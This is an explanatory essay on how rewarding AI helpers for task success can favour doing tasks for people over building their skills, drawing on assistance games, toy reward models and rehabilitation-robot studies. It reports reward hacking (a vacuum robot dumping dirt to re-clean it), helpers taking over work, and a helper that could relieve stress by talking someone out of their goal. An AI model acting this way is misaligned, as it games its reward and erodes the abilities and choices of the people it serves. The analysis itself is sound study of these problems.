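# AI helpers that create dependence instead of competence

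## Helping someone succeed and helping someone become able

An AI helper acts alongside a person to bring about something the person wants. It may be a robot in the same room, or software that shares control of a drone with its pilot. Developers often train such helpers with a reward, a number that training tries to increase, and the obvious choice is to reward the helper when the person's goal is achieved. But a helper can usually achieve a goal in more than one way, and some of these ways leave the person unable to achieve it alone.

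Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects aside so the person can walk through, or it could carry the person to the far end. Du and colleagues write that either kind of help may be appropriate, depending on the situation, and that the line between assisting someone and solving the task for them is not clearly defined.

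A success reward rewards the helper whenever the person's goal is achieved, no matter who did the work. It therefore rewards a robot both for clearing a person's path and for carrying a person past the obstacles. If the robot is away the next day, the person whose path it cleared can walk through again, while the person it carried is stuck behind the same objects. Neither person has become any better at moving heavy objects, though.

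### A person, a helper and a hidden goal

Researchers describe such cases precisely by dividing time into steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, meaning where the person, the robot and the objects are. The person and the robot each take an *action*, and the state changes, perhaps partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Each step yields a reward, possibly zero, and training searches for a policy that makes the total reward large.

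A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The total is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, averaged over the possible random outcomes.

Du and colleagues treat the robot as the only decision-maker. The person also follows a policy aimed at some goal, but they model the person's moves as part of how the robot's environment changes. The person's policy may be so poor that it would never reach the goal without help.

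If the helper knows the person's goal, helping is an ordinary planning problem. Usually it doesn't know the goal and has to infer it from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the example of a person and a robot building with blocks, where only the person knows which Tetris shape they want. The robot assigns a probability to each possible shape and updates it after each of the person's actions. If there are two equally likely shapes, and the person places a block in a spot they are four times as likely to choose when they want the first shape, the robot's probability for that shape rises from 50% to 80%. This kind of inference can also be wrong. In another example from Du and colleagues, a robot operates several doors and infers from the person's movements that they want door B, when they are heading for door C.

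The standard formal model of a helper that must find out what a person wants is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from an older technique that infers a person's reward from their behaviour. Applied naively, that technique would lead a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning to learn that coffee is valuable and try to get some for itself. To avoid this, the paper makes the *person's* reward the robot's objective. The human and the robot act in the same world and share a reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that encodes what the person wants. Only the person sees θ, but both players see the state and each other's actions. The score of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum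 of the shared reward.

In their example, a person makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, they would make two paperclips when working alone. A robot that expects people to act as if alone, and that began with every preference equally likely, would infer that their preference for paperclips could be anywhere from slight to total. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 on their own turn, but the robot concludes that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better overall by giving a worse demonstration, because it leads the robot to a more accurate estimate of their preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that nobody has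 to write teaching or learning into the objective, because the shared reward already makes both worthwhile.

However, the person teaches the robot about the goal, and the robot teaches the person nothing. The lessons don't involve the person's skill at making paperclips, so a person who can make two items would still make two after a thousand rounds with the robot.

Later work on assistance games has tackled larger problems and proved theoretical results. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible target houses. Earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game in which the person sees a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only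 the person's actions. Their learning methods run efficiently and, over many rounds, approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint reward. They also proved that achieving any larger fraction is computationally intractable. Helping someone succeed is therefore a hard problem even when the assistant doesn't also have to build the person's skill.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the assistance game is the wrong model for a coach. It requires one shared reward, but a learner wants to do well now, while a coach should care how the learner will do later, alone. They therefore give the two players different rewards. Their criticism is a little unfair, because the problem lies more in how people have set up the game so far than in the shared reward. As Laidlaw and colleagues note, θ can stand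 for any information that encodes the shared goal, and a person's goal might well be to become a good pilot. For that goal to have any effect, the state would have to include the person's skill, and the helper's actions would have to be able to change it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their helper with a simulated builder whose policy stayed fixed, so the helper could not make the builder better or worse at building.

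### Four meanings of "help"

"It helped me" can mean that the task went well, that I can now do it myself, or that I got to do it my way. One of these can be true without the others, and the research on AI helpers is hard to follow unless readers keep four quantities separate.

*Assisted performance* is how well the task goes while the helper is active. Laidlaw and colleagues measured it with a simulated builder, which completed about 71% of the target house alone, using about 200 block placements and removals. With the helper, the pair completed about 80%, and the builder made 158 placements and removals. Real players also needed fewer actions with the helper.

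Assisted performance can be excellent even when the person contributes nothing. In Wang and colleagues' drone-racing system, the drone executes λ times the command an expert program would give plus (1 − λ) times the learner's command. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the learner steers at −0.4 while the program would steer at +0.6, the drone steers at +0.1. When λ is 1, the program has full control of the steering and the learner's inputs have no effect. Engineers call this joint control *shared autonomy*, though a person whose inputs the software overrides has little autonomy in the usual sense.

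*Unaided performance* is how well the person does the task without the helper. The World Health Organization's classification of functioning and disability, in use since 2001, makes a similar distinction between "capacity", what someone can do in a standardised environment such as a clinic, and "performance", what they actually do in their usual one. WHO's *The ICF* (2024) describes optional codes for capacity with assistance and performance without it. This distinction only loosely matches the one between aided and unaided performance, because a person's usual environment may or may not include a helper. But in both cases, a score means little unless one knows what help the person had when it was measured.

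*Competence* is the lasting skill that produces unaided performance, but performance can change while competence stays the same. Once the robot has cleared the hallway, the person can get through without its help. Their unaided performance has gone from zero to perfect, but their competence is the same because only the hallway changed. Performance can also drop without any loss of competence, as when a skilled pilot clips a gate on a bad lap. Nobody observes competence directly. Wang and colleagues treat it as a hidden quantity, and their coach estimates it from how quickly the learner gets from gate to gate, which is only evidence of skill.

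*Autonomy* means directing one's actions by goals and reasons one endorses. A person can have the skill for a task and still lack autonomy. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse with 14 years' experience, who was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's AI system raised a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen the woman's dialysis catheter, and he warned that her failing kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

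The story rests largely on Hart's account, because the hospital would not comment on the case and said that it regards AI as a support for its staff's judgement. Hart also held his ground, so the attempt to overrule him failed. Had he obeyed, his skill would not have changed, but he would have been following a protocol instead of making the decision himself.

The reverse case is just as common. Someone who cannot wash, dress or cook without help may still be as autonomous as anyone. The United Nations (2019) committee on the rights of persons with disabilities, in its commentary on the right to live independently, holds that independence is freedom of choice and control and should not be reduced to the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. What the committee calls personal assistance must be directed by the disabled person, who recruits, trains and supervises the assistant and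 decides who does what, when and how.

### Dependence, and the trouble with paying for success

*Dependence* is a state in which the person's success would fall sharply without the helper. Dependence in this sense is not necessarily bad. WHO illustrates its classification with two men who have the same spinal cord injury and the same difficulty in walking. One faces barriers in public transport and building design, and his working life suffers. The other has suitable buildings, equipment and family support, and has no problems with employment or sport. He depends on that support and would lose much of his work and sport without it, but it would be odd to call him the worse off of the two.

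The gap between assisted and unaided performance is a rough measure of dependence, but it can grow because the helper improves or because the person loses skill. Suppose a drone pilot lands safely six times in ten alone and nine times in ten with a helper. If a better helper raises the assisted figure to ten, the gap widens even though the pilot is no worse. If instead the pilot manages only four landings in ten alone after a year of constant help, the gap widens because the pilot has lost skill. Measuring only the assisted landings would miss this loss, which appears only when the helper is absent.

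*Proxy failure*, often called Goodhart's law, occurs when a measure stops tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example about a vacuum robot. Its designers want a clean floor and reward it for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so the best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again repeatedly. Cleaning up dirt was a good sign of a clean floor until the robot optimized for it. They also cite Steven Kerr's 1975 management paper on the same problem, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B."

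Rewarding a helper for the person's success works well when success is all the person wants. A traveller with a heavy suitcase, for example, only wants to get it up the stairs. A student, a trainee pilot or a patient in rehabilitation wants to become able to do something themselves, and success with help is only a sign of that ability. It is a fairly good sign while the helper is weak, because most of the success has to come from the person, but this stops being true as the helper gets stronger.

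Researchers have proposed rewarding AI helpers for something other than success. Du and colleagues would reward the helper for the person's control over their surroundings, measured by a quantity called empowerment. Wang and colleagues would reward a coach for how well the learner would do if the help stopped. Another proposal would reward support for the person's autonomy. Each reward is still a numerical stand-in for the real goal, and training will favour whatever raises the number most easily, as it did with the vacuum robot. Do these rewards work better than rewarding success, or do they fail in other ways?

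## Why a reward for success favours doing the task for the person

Suppose someone is assembling a flat-pack wardrobe and keeps putting the side panels on backwards, while a robot that is good at building wardrobes stands nearby. A well-meaning developer could reward the robot for sharing the person's aims, for finishing what the person seems to be doing, or for making the person less miserable. Any of these rewards would probably lead the robot to build the wardrobe itself, even though they all sound like ways of caring about the person.

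### Three rewards that sound like care

The simplest option is to give the helper the same reward as the person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that if developers know what someone is trying to achieve, they can use it directly as the helper's reward and train the helper in the ordinary way. Suppose a robot is helping someone assemble a wardrobe, and both get a reward of 1 when it is standing and 0 until then. The reward is the same whoever does the assembly, but with discounting, a wardrobe finished in ten minutes is worth more than one finished this evening. Because the robot is faster, it gets more reward by assembling the wardrobe itself than by leaving the work to the person.

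Without such a reward to copy, the helper can infer the goal, like the robot that guessed at Tetris shapes. It does this by *inverse planning*, which means looking for a goal that would make the person's actions sensible. Research on how this goes wrong is mostly about helpers that infer the wrong goal. Du and colleagues, for example, point out that inference is hard when there are many possible goals or when nobody can list the candidates. But suppose the robot is certain, and right, that the person wants a wardrobe. It finishes the wardrobe, and the person still can't build one. Better inference can even make this worse, because a robot that knows the design can take over at once instead of watching the person work for a while to figure it out.

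A developer might instead reward the robot for reducing the person's distress. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, draw on Buddhist ethics to propose principles for building AI, including *boundless care*, an unconditional concern for the flourishing of all beings. They express it with free energy, a quantity from neuroscience that measures roughly how badly a system's beliefs fit its observations and its built-in expectations. The system can lower this quantity by revising its beliefs or by acting on the world. Their formula is:

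F = ∫ q(s, w, u) ln [ q(s, w, u) / ( p(o | s, w, γ) p(s, w | u) p(u) ) ] ds dw du

Here s stands for the AI system's own states, w for other people's well-being, u for the system's possible courses of action, and o for what it observes. The q terms are the system's current beliefs, and the p terms are its model of how all these things relate. The parameter γ makes the formula a caring one by setting how much evidence about other people's well-being counts. Laukkonen and colleagues would raise γ for signs of distress, so that someone else's suffering registers as an error for the system to correct.

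Swearing at a side panel is a sign of distress, and building the wardrobe for the person ends it. The formula has no separate term for whether they could build the next one themselves. Someone could count that ability as part of w, but the formula doesn't require it.

Laukkonen and colleagues recognise this danger and warn against "Dumb Compassion", their name for a drive to help that lacks insight into what causes the distress. They also write that a caring system needs goals on many timescales, so that it can recognise when suffering serves a longer-term purpose, as it can in raising a child. These are good answers, but they aren't part of the formula, and it's not clear how a developer would add them to it. In their experiment, they prompted GPT-4o with their principles and had an automated evaluator rate the safety of its responses to 100 harmful requests. Most of the prompts raised the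 scores, but the experiment involved no learners, so it can't show whether boundless care would help anyone learn.

The term "boundless care" builds on work by Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022). *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* defines *stress* as the gap between current and optimal conditions, *care* as concern for relieving stress, and *intelligence* as the capacity to identify and seek such relief. Its main claim is that care drives intelligence. A bacterium manages the sugar around it, and a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. An agent that takes on the troubles of others has to understand and affect far more of the world. Doctor and colleagues argue that this care increases the agent's own intelligence, but they don't claim that the recipient becomes more capable.

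Doctor and colleagues don't rule out teaching, though. Their ideal is the Bodhisattva, a figure in Mahayana Buddhism who vows to seek awakening for the benefit of all beings, and whose work includes assisting others "in achieving their own ultimate potential". Anyone who took that ideal seriously would sometimes teach. But the mechanism they describe for machines is much less demanding. One system signals its stress to another, which then acts to lower that stress. They suggest that such arrangements could be a foundation for artificial Bodhisattvas. The person with the wardrobe is signalling stress, and the robot can relieve it without the person learning anything. Since stress is the gap between what the person has and what they want, the robot could even close it by talking them out of wanting a wardrobe.

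### A hundred tasks

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much reward a helper would lose by teaching. In it, a person has 100 wardrobes to build. The helper succeeds at each with probability 0.95, and the person alone with probability 0.5. The helper can let the person build the first ten as lessons. The person's average probability of success is 0.7 during the lessons and 0.9 when working alone afterwards. On each task, the helper is absent with probability q. Each finished wardrobe earns a reward of 1, without discounting.

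A helper that always helps produces a success rate of 0.95 when it is present and 0.5 when it is absent. If it is absent with probability q, the average is 0.95 − 0.45q. After the ten lessons, the average is 0.95 − 0.05q. The lessons yield seven successes whether or not the helper is present, because it doesn't help during them.

| Expected successes | Always help | Teach first |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 tasks | 9.5 − 4.5q | 7 |
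| Other 90 tasks | 85.5 − 40.5q | 85.5 − 4.5q |
| All 100 tasks | 95 − 45q | 92.5 − 4.5q |

Teaching therefore produces −2.5 + 40.5q more wardrobes than always helping. The lessons reduce the total by 2.5 wardrobes, and all of the benefit comes from tasks where the helper is away. The two policies break even when q is 2.5/40.5, or about 0.06. Teaching produces about 2.1 fewer wardrobes than always helping if the helper is absent 1% of the time, and 5.6 more if it is absent 20% of the time.

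A reward for reducing distress gives nearly the same results. If each failure causes one unit of distress, minimising distress is the same as maximising successes. If working alone also causes 0.2 units of distress per task, whether or not the person succeeds, the difference becomes −4.5 + 42.5q, and teaching earns more reward only when the helper is away more than about 11% of the time.

Short-sightedness explains only part of this. Planning further ahead favours teaching if the helper is sometimes absent. With 1,000 wardrobes ahead instead of 100, teaching is worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.6%. But when q is zero, teaching loses 2.5 wardrobes whether there are a hundred tasks ahead or a million. Even a perfectly far-sighted helper never teaches if it is always present, because it correctly predicts that the person will never need the skill.

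Economists have found something similar for human decision-makers. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) restates a model by Caosun and Aral in which someone chooses how much of a worker's job to hand over to AI while discounting future output. It sets the discount rate at 0.33 for a manager and 0.10 for the worker. If these are yearly rates, output three years from now counts for about 37% of its present value to the manager and 74% to the worker, so it matters a good deal whose rate is used. But Caosun and Aral showed that in their model even a forward-looking decision-maker can rationally adopt AI and end up with lasting skill loss, which they call an "augmentation trap".

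A better helper also teaches less, whether it is better because it fails less or because it is available more often. If the helper in the furniture example never fails, teaching means giving up 3 wardrobes instead of 2.5, and the break-even point rises to about 7%. If the helper is available more often, q falls towards the break-even point. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) makes the same distinction between *capability*, how good an AI system's output is when it works, and *reliability*, how often it works. The paper models a firm that decides how far to involve a worker whom the AI outperforms. Involving the worker reduces output now, and if the worker can't leave, it is worthwhile only because the firm may need a fallback when the AI fails. The chance of needing that fallback plays the same role as q in the furniture example.

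Their model has two complications that the furniture example lacks. In their account, workers build skill best alongside a system that mostly works but occasionally fails, so the firm may involve them most when reliability is middling. And if workers can change jobs, firms may have to attract them by offering a chance to build skill. Perhaps people will likewise abandon AI helpers that teach them nothing. A reward for success doesn't itself create that pressure, so it would have to come from elsewhere.

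So far the reward has counted every wardrobe, including those the person builds alone, which developers often can't see. If they score only the sessions in which the helper is present, the 40.5q term disappears and teaching changes the total by −2.5(1 − q), which is a loss at every q below 1. Even if the person went from very bad to excellent at building wardrobes alone, the score would include only the ten worse sessions at the start and none of the later improvement.

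When users rate a chatbot conversation, they rate an exchange that included the chatbot's help, not what they can do without it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that short-term preference signals will often reward behaviour that saves users effort, speeds up completion or makes them feel more capable, but show little about whether their abilities are growing or shrinking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) warns that systems optimised for immediate helpfulness may undermine people's long-term capabilities. Some users surely give high ratings to a chatbot that makes them think, but they have to rate it before they have had a chance to use what they learned.

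### Changing the assumptions

The model overstates the benefit of teaching because it treats the person as learning during lessons but not when the helper is away, although the person works alone in both cases. Suppose instead that every unaided task teaches equally well, and that ten of them raise the person's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9. If q is 0.2 and the helper always helps when it can, the person builds 20 wardrobes alone, ten while learning and ten at the trained rate, and succeeds at 16. The helper succeeds at 76 of the other 80, for a total of 92. The teaching helper reaches only 91.6, because it gives up some of its own more reliable work to provide practice the person would have got anyway. Under this assumption, deliberate teaching never produces more successes than always helping at any q below 1. To do so, it would have to teach the person more per task than working alone in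 the helper's absence does, for instance by choosing tasks of the right difficulty.

In the original model, the person also keeps the skill for good. If each later task instead erases 5% of the remaining gain, the lessons are worth much less, and the break-even point rises from 6% to about 20%. Maintaining the skill through practice sacrifices few successes compared with training, since letting a person with a 0.9 success rate do a task loses only 0.05 successes on average. But if the helper is always present, a reward for success gives it no more reason to maintain the person's skill than to teach it.

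Models of skill loss differ on how far a person's skill would fall. In Caosun and Aral's equation, skill settles at a fraction 1 − u of the worker's potential, where u is the share of work that goes to the AI, so handing over half the work leaves half the potential skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, get (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) when the share p stays fixed, where Δ is the strength of forgetting. With their default Δ of 2, handing over half the work leaves a third of full skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) proves that more AI assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards, but this follows quite directly from its assumption that assistance and effort are perfect substitutes. Huang and Vishnoi say they chose their equations to study the general pattern and did not calibrate them to real people, and none of the three models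 can be used to predict how quickly a furniture assembler would lose skill.

The result is different for a weaker helper, such as one that succeeds with probability 0.8 when the person could reach 0.9. Ten lessons now mean one fewer wardrobe assembled, and afterwards the helper should let the person do everything. Even with q at zero, teaching yields 88 successes against 80 for always helping. With a helper that is always present, teaching yields more successes over 100 tasks as long as the helper's success rate is below 0.88. A success reward therefore favours competence when the helper is clearly worse than the person could become, and the conflict appears as the helper improves.

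Even with the weaker helper, the benefit of teaching comes late. In a trial of 15 tasks, always helping gives 12 successes and teaching gives 11.5. Teaching catches up only at task 20, so a developer who runs a shorter trial and keeps whichever policy scores better would choose always helping, which does worse in the long run.

Huang and Vishnoi study the same mistake when the learner makes it. In their model, people delegate more whenever the AI's results beat their own current results, regardless of how good they could become. The model has two stable long-run outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and small differences at the start can determine which one a person reaches. This holds for any imperfect AI, even one far worse than the learner could become. With a more capable AI, more starting points lead to full delegation, and delegating looks successful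 for longer. They stress that this can happen without misaligned incentives.

A helper with limited time has a better reason to teach. Suppose it serves two people at once but can attend to only one of them. Without teaching, each round of two tasks yields 0.95 + 0.5, or 1.45 successes. If a lesson takes up all of the helper's attention, a round with a lesson yields 0.7 + 0.5, or 1.2, so ten such rounds lose 2.5 successes. The trained person then works alone while the helper assists the other, which yields 1.85 successes per round, a gain of 36 over the next 90 rounds. This may be part of why parents and teachers, who are short of time, want children to learn to tie their own shoelaces.

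But the helper would never teach the other person, because a round with both people trained still yields 0.95 + 0.9 = 1.85. When the helper is scarce, it is worth training only enough people to do the tasks it can't get to. Software can run in many copies, and if there are enough for everyone, that reason to teach even one person disappears.

### A person who wants to learn

The best defence of assistance games is that all these calculations leave out something the person may care about. Suppose that being able to build a wardrobe is worth v wardrobes to them, on top of any wardrobes they build. The advantage of teaching over always helping becomes −2.5 + 40.5q + v. If the person would give up three wardrobes to learn, a helper that knows this should teach even if it is never absent. The helper's reward is still the person's reward, but it now correctly includes the value they place on the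 skill. Many people value skills in this way. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) lists performance driving, surgical training and rehabilitation as areas where human skill is itself the goal.

Wang and colleagues leave this case out, because the learner in their drone-racing game earns reward only for task performance and is "happy to lean on the coach". But they assumed this about their learner rather than finding it to be true of learners in general, so the reply succeeds in principle.

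The helper still has to work out what v is, and its evidence is mostly that the person accepts help. Suppose the helper is never absent and assigns equal probability to the person wanting only wardrobes (v = 0) and also wanting to learn (v = 10). Teaching is then worth 10 × 0.5 − 2.5 = 2.5 wardrobes on average, so the helper should teach even before it has any evidence. It should stop only if the probability that the person wants to learn falls below 25%.

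Suppose the helper first offers to help with a few small jobs. People who only want the result accept 95% of such offers. People who want to learn accept 80%, because they're tired or in a hurry. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the person only wants the result by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. After seven acceptances in a row, the probability that the person wants to learn has dropped from 50% to 23%, and the helper stops teaching. About one in five people who want to learn would accept seven times in a row.

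That helper accurately predicts how people behave. If it instead assumes that people who want to learn accept only 30% of its offers to do the task, a single acceptance leaves it with a 24% estimate that the person wants to learn, and it gives up on teaching them. Such people actually accept 80% of the time, so it gives up on four out of five of them after one offer.

People who want to learn probably still accept a lot of help. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term drawbacks. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical reasoning, but the participants overestimated how well they had done with it. Someone who thinks they are doing well has little reason to turn down help. According to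 *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), workers may not notice that they are handing their thinking over to an AI. A helper would misjudge these people if it treated each acceptance of help as a deliberate choice not to learn.

People may not know whether they would rather do a task themselves or have it done for them. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a robot that assists someone who is still discovering what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine with several levers, each with its own unknown payout. The person learns about the levers by pulling them, while the robot sees which levers the person pulls but not what they pay. The robot can misjudge the person's preferences if it infers them from these choices, because the early ones are experiments. Chan and colleagues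 also found that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the robot, because the result depends on how clearly their choices convey what they have learned. Someone who has always had a helper has never tried doing the task alone, so they haven't had the chance to learn whether they prefer it.

Besides watching, the helper could ask, or step back once and see whether the person reaches for the screwdriver. An assistance game can reward this kind of test. Knowing the setting also helps. In a flight school, a helper might start out 95% sure that the person wants to learn. The person would then have to accept help 24 times in a row to bring that below 25%. If learners accept help 80% of the time, only about one in 200 would do so. A general-purpose assistant that is asked to fix some code has no comparable starting point. The request could come from a student or from someone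 who never wants to see the code again, and both will probably accept the fix.

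## How people adapt to a helper that always steps in

People who get constant help change how hard they try. The furniture model left this out, because the person in it tried equally hard however much the helper did. Engineers who build rehabilitation robots have studied the change closely, since a robot that holds someone's arm can measure how much of the lifting it does.

### Who lifts the arm?

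Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, tested a robot that assists arm movement on 11 people whose arms were still weak six months or more after a stroke. Each patient moved a hand to follow a target on a screen. When the hand missed, the robot pushed it towards the target. The robot also learned how much force the arm needed at each position, so it could supply that force in advance. With this help, all 11 patients reached every target.

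But the robot ended up doing nearly all the lifting. In a simpler task, where the patients moved a hand from side to side, the robot's upward force climbed until it was carrying almost the full weight of the arm. This happened even with mildly impaired patients, who could have done much of the lifting themselves, and even though everyone had been told to take an active part. Rehabilitation researchers call this *slacking*, though the patients weren't doing it on purpose. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small.

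Wolbrecht and colleagues also tried a version of the robot whose force decays while errors are small, which engineers call *assist-as-needed*. This robot gave less force to patients with milder impairments. The hand strayed further from the target than before, but still by less than 2 cm. The patients stopped letting the robot do the work, even though the researchers had set the decay just slow enough for the robot to move a completely limp arm to the targets.

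### A trade between error and effort

Why would someone who is trying to lift their arm stop lifting it? According to Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues, in *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort*, the nervous system keeps down a weighted sum of error and effort. *Computational neurorehabilitation* writes this cost as:

V = αe² + βu²

Here e is the error, u is the effort, and α and β are their weights. "Greedy" means the system lowers the cost of the next movement without planning further ahead. When the error is zero, easing off slightly reduces effort immediately but adds almost nothing to the error term, because the square of a small error is tiny. So a person who is making no errors will tend to work a little less.

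A small model with invented numbers shows what happens when a robot joins in. The task needs a total force of 1, the person supplies u and the robot supplies F, so the error is e = 1 − u − F. If error counts four times as much as effort, a small step towards lower cost gives the person this rule for the next round:

new u = 0.9u + 0.4e

The person keeps 90% of their previous effort and adds 40% of the error. When they work alone, they settle at an effort of 0.8 and an error of 0.2, where the effort they lose each round (0.08) equals the effort the error adds. The robot follows a similar rule:

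new F = fF + 0.2e

The robot's *forgetting factor*, f, is the share of its force that it keeps from one round to the next. A robot with f = 1 never reduces its force.

| Robot | Person's effort | Robot's force | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| f = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| f = 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| f = 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| f = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that never relaxes takes over the whole task, although it corrects errors only half as strongly as the person does. Whenever the person eases off, a small error appears, and the person makes two-thirds of the correction while the robot makes a third. The person then eases off again, but the robot keeps its third. The robot's force stops growing only when the error is zero, and even then the person's effort keeps shrinking by 10% a round, so the pair can't settle until the person is doing nothing. A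 robot with a much weaker response to error would also take over the whole task, but more slowly.

Error falls with each row of the table, so a developer who rewarded the robot only for accuracy would end up with f = 1. The pair's results keep improving as the robot takes over. If the robot joins someone who has been working alone, error drops from 0.2 to about 0.03 over 50 rounds, while the person's effort drops from 0.8 to 0.18.

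If the robot breaks down at that point, the error jumps to 0.82. The person then recovers quickly, closing half of the remaining gap each round, and is back to an effort of 0.76 after four rounds. In this model, slacking doesn't destroy any skill. But when a pilot's autopilot switches off, the first round alone can be enough for a crash. For a stroke patient, effort is supposed to be the treatment, so a session without it may be wasted.

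The trade-off between error and effort doesn't fully explain how people use their muscles. *Physically interacting humans regulate muscle coactivation to improve visuo-haptic perception* applied a rule of the same form to how people stiffen their arms while physically linked to a partner. The rule predicted more stiffening whenever tracking errors were larger, but the measurements showed a different pattern.

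### How fast the robot has to let go

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, measured how people adapt to a robot's force and then designed a robot to match. Ten healthy people walked on a treadmill while a robot pushed one leg upwards in mid-stride, with a peak force of about 6% of their body weight. At first they stepped too high, but within tens of steps they learned to push back. When the robot suddenly stopped pushing, their steps were off again for a while because they were still countering the missing force. This *after-effect* is a useful test because it appears only if the person has learned to counter the force themselves.

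The same robot could also help, by cancelling part of its own push. Emken and colleagues chose the help that would minimise:

J = ½(error)² + ½λR²

The error is measured in the height of the next step, R is the helping force, and λ sets the penalty on using that force. If λ is zero, only the error counts, so the optimal robot cancels the whole push and leaves the person nothing to learn. A positive λ makes the robot reduce its force when errors are small, and do so faster than the person reduces theirs. Emken and colleagues regard this faster reduction as the condition for assist-as-needed to work.

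Based on earlier data from ten people, a walker keeps an estimated 76% of the countering force, on average, from one step to the next when there is no error. After five such steps, only about a quarter would be left. With the chosen penalty of λ = 0.1, the robot's forgetting factor is about 0.40, well below the person's 0.76.

With this robot, people made much smaller errors at the start and still learned, but the help never faded to zero because the robot kept responding to normal variation in their step height. Emken and colleagues then made it ignore errors within three standard deviations of the walker's usual step height. With this change, the help faded to zero, and the after-effects didn't differ significantly from those of people who had learned without help.

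Four of the ten also walked with a robot whose forgetting factor was 0.90, so it relaxed more slowly than the average person. By the end, it cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the after-effects were significantly smaller than after learning without help. This is good evidence that a robot that relaxes slowly takes over the task. It is weaker evidence for a threshold at the person's own rate, because Emken and colleagues tested one value far below the average and one above it. In the invented model, the person does slightly less as f rises, with no abrupt change when f passes the person's 0.9. People's forgetting factors also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.21 around the 0.76 average, so some walkers may hold on to their effort for longer than a robot set at 0.90.

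The evidence that slacking harms recovery is thinner than the evidence that it happens. Emken and colleagues point out that adapting to a push on a healthy leg isn't rehabilitation, which takes months. Wolbrecht and colleagues didn't test whether their patients recovered better with the decaying force. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) describes an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more had smaller gains, but those patients may have differed in other ways too. It also reports that patients don't improve appreciably when the robot moves their limb without any effort from them. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a walking robot, that did little to prevent slacking, and the other used a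 robot that moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive. Both results are what one would expect if slacking harms recovery, but two trials are not many.

Patients can still benefit from a robot's physical help. Reinkensmeyer argues that it can motivate them, because they see the movements they intend succeed. Some people can barely move the arm without help, so they would get very little practice on their own. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* found no sign of slacking in two patients whose robot adjusted its help to how well they were moving, although two patients are too few to settle much.

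### Wrong lessons and missing errors

Even a learner who never slacks can learn the wrong thing. In the earlier drone example, the learner steered the wrong way, but the blended command turned the drone the right way. If the drone gets through the gate, the learner has been rewarded for a mistake, and someone who learns by repeating whatever worked will make that mistake again.

*Proximal State Nudging* argues that ordinary shared autonomy often fails to teach partly because learners may credit their own incorrect input with a good result that the helper produced. Operators of such systems may also be unable to tell their inputs from the helper's corrections. The paper's proposed system therefore reduces help in situations where it estimates that the learner has most to gain, so that the results depend more on what the learner did. The argument is sensible, but the paper uses it to justify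 the design and doesn't measure how often learners make this mistake.

Mistaking the helper's successes for one's own could do more damage than slacking. When the robot leaves, someone who has been slacking notices a large error and starts working again. The drone pilot also notices a large error, but has to unlearn the wrong habit before learning the right one. How long that takes presumably depends on whether the pilot can work out that the earlier successes came from the helper.

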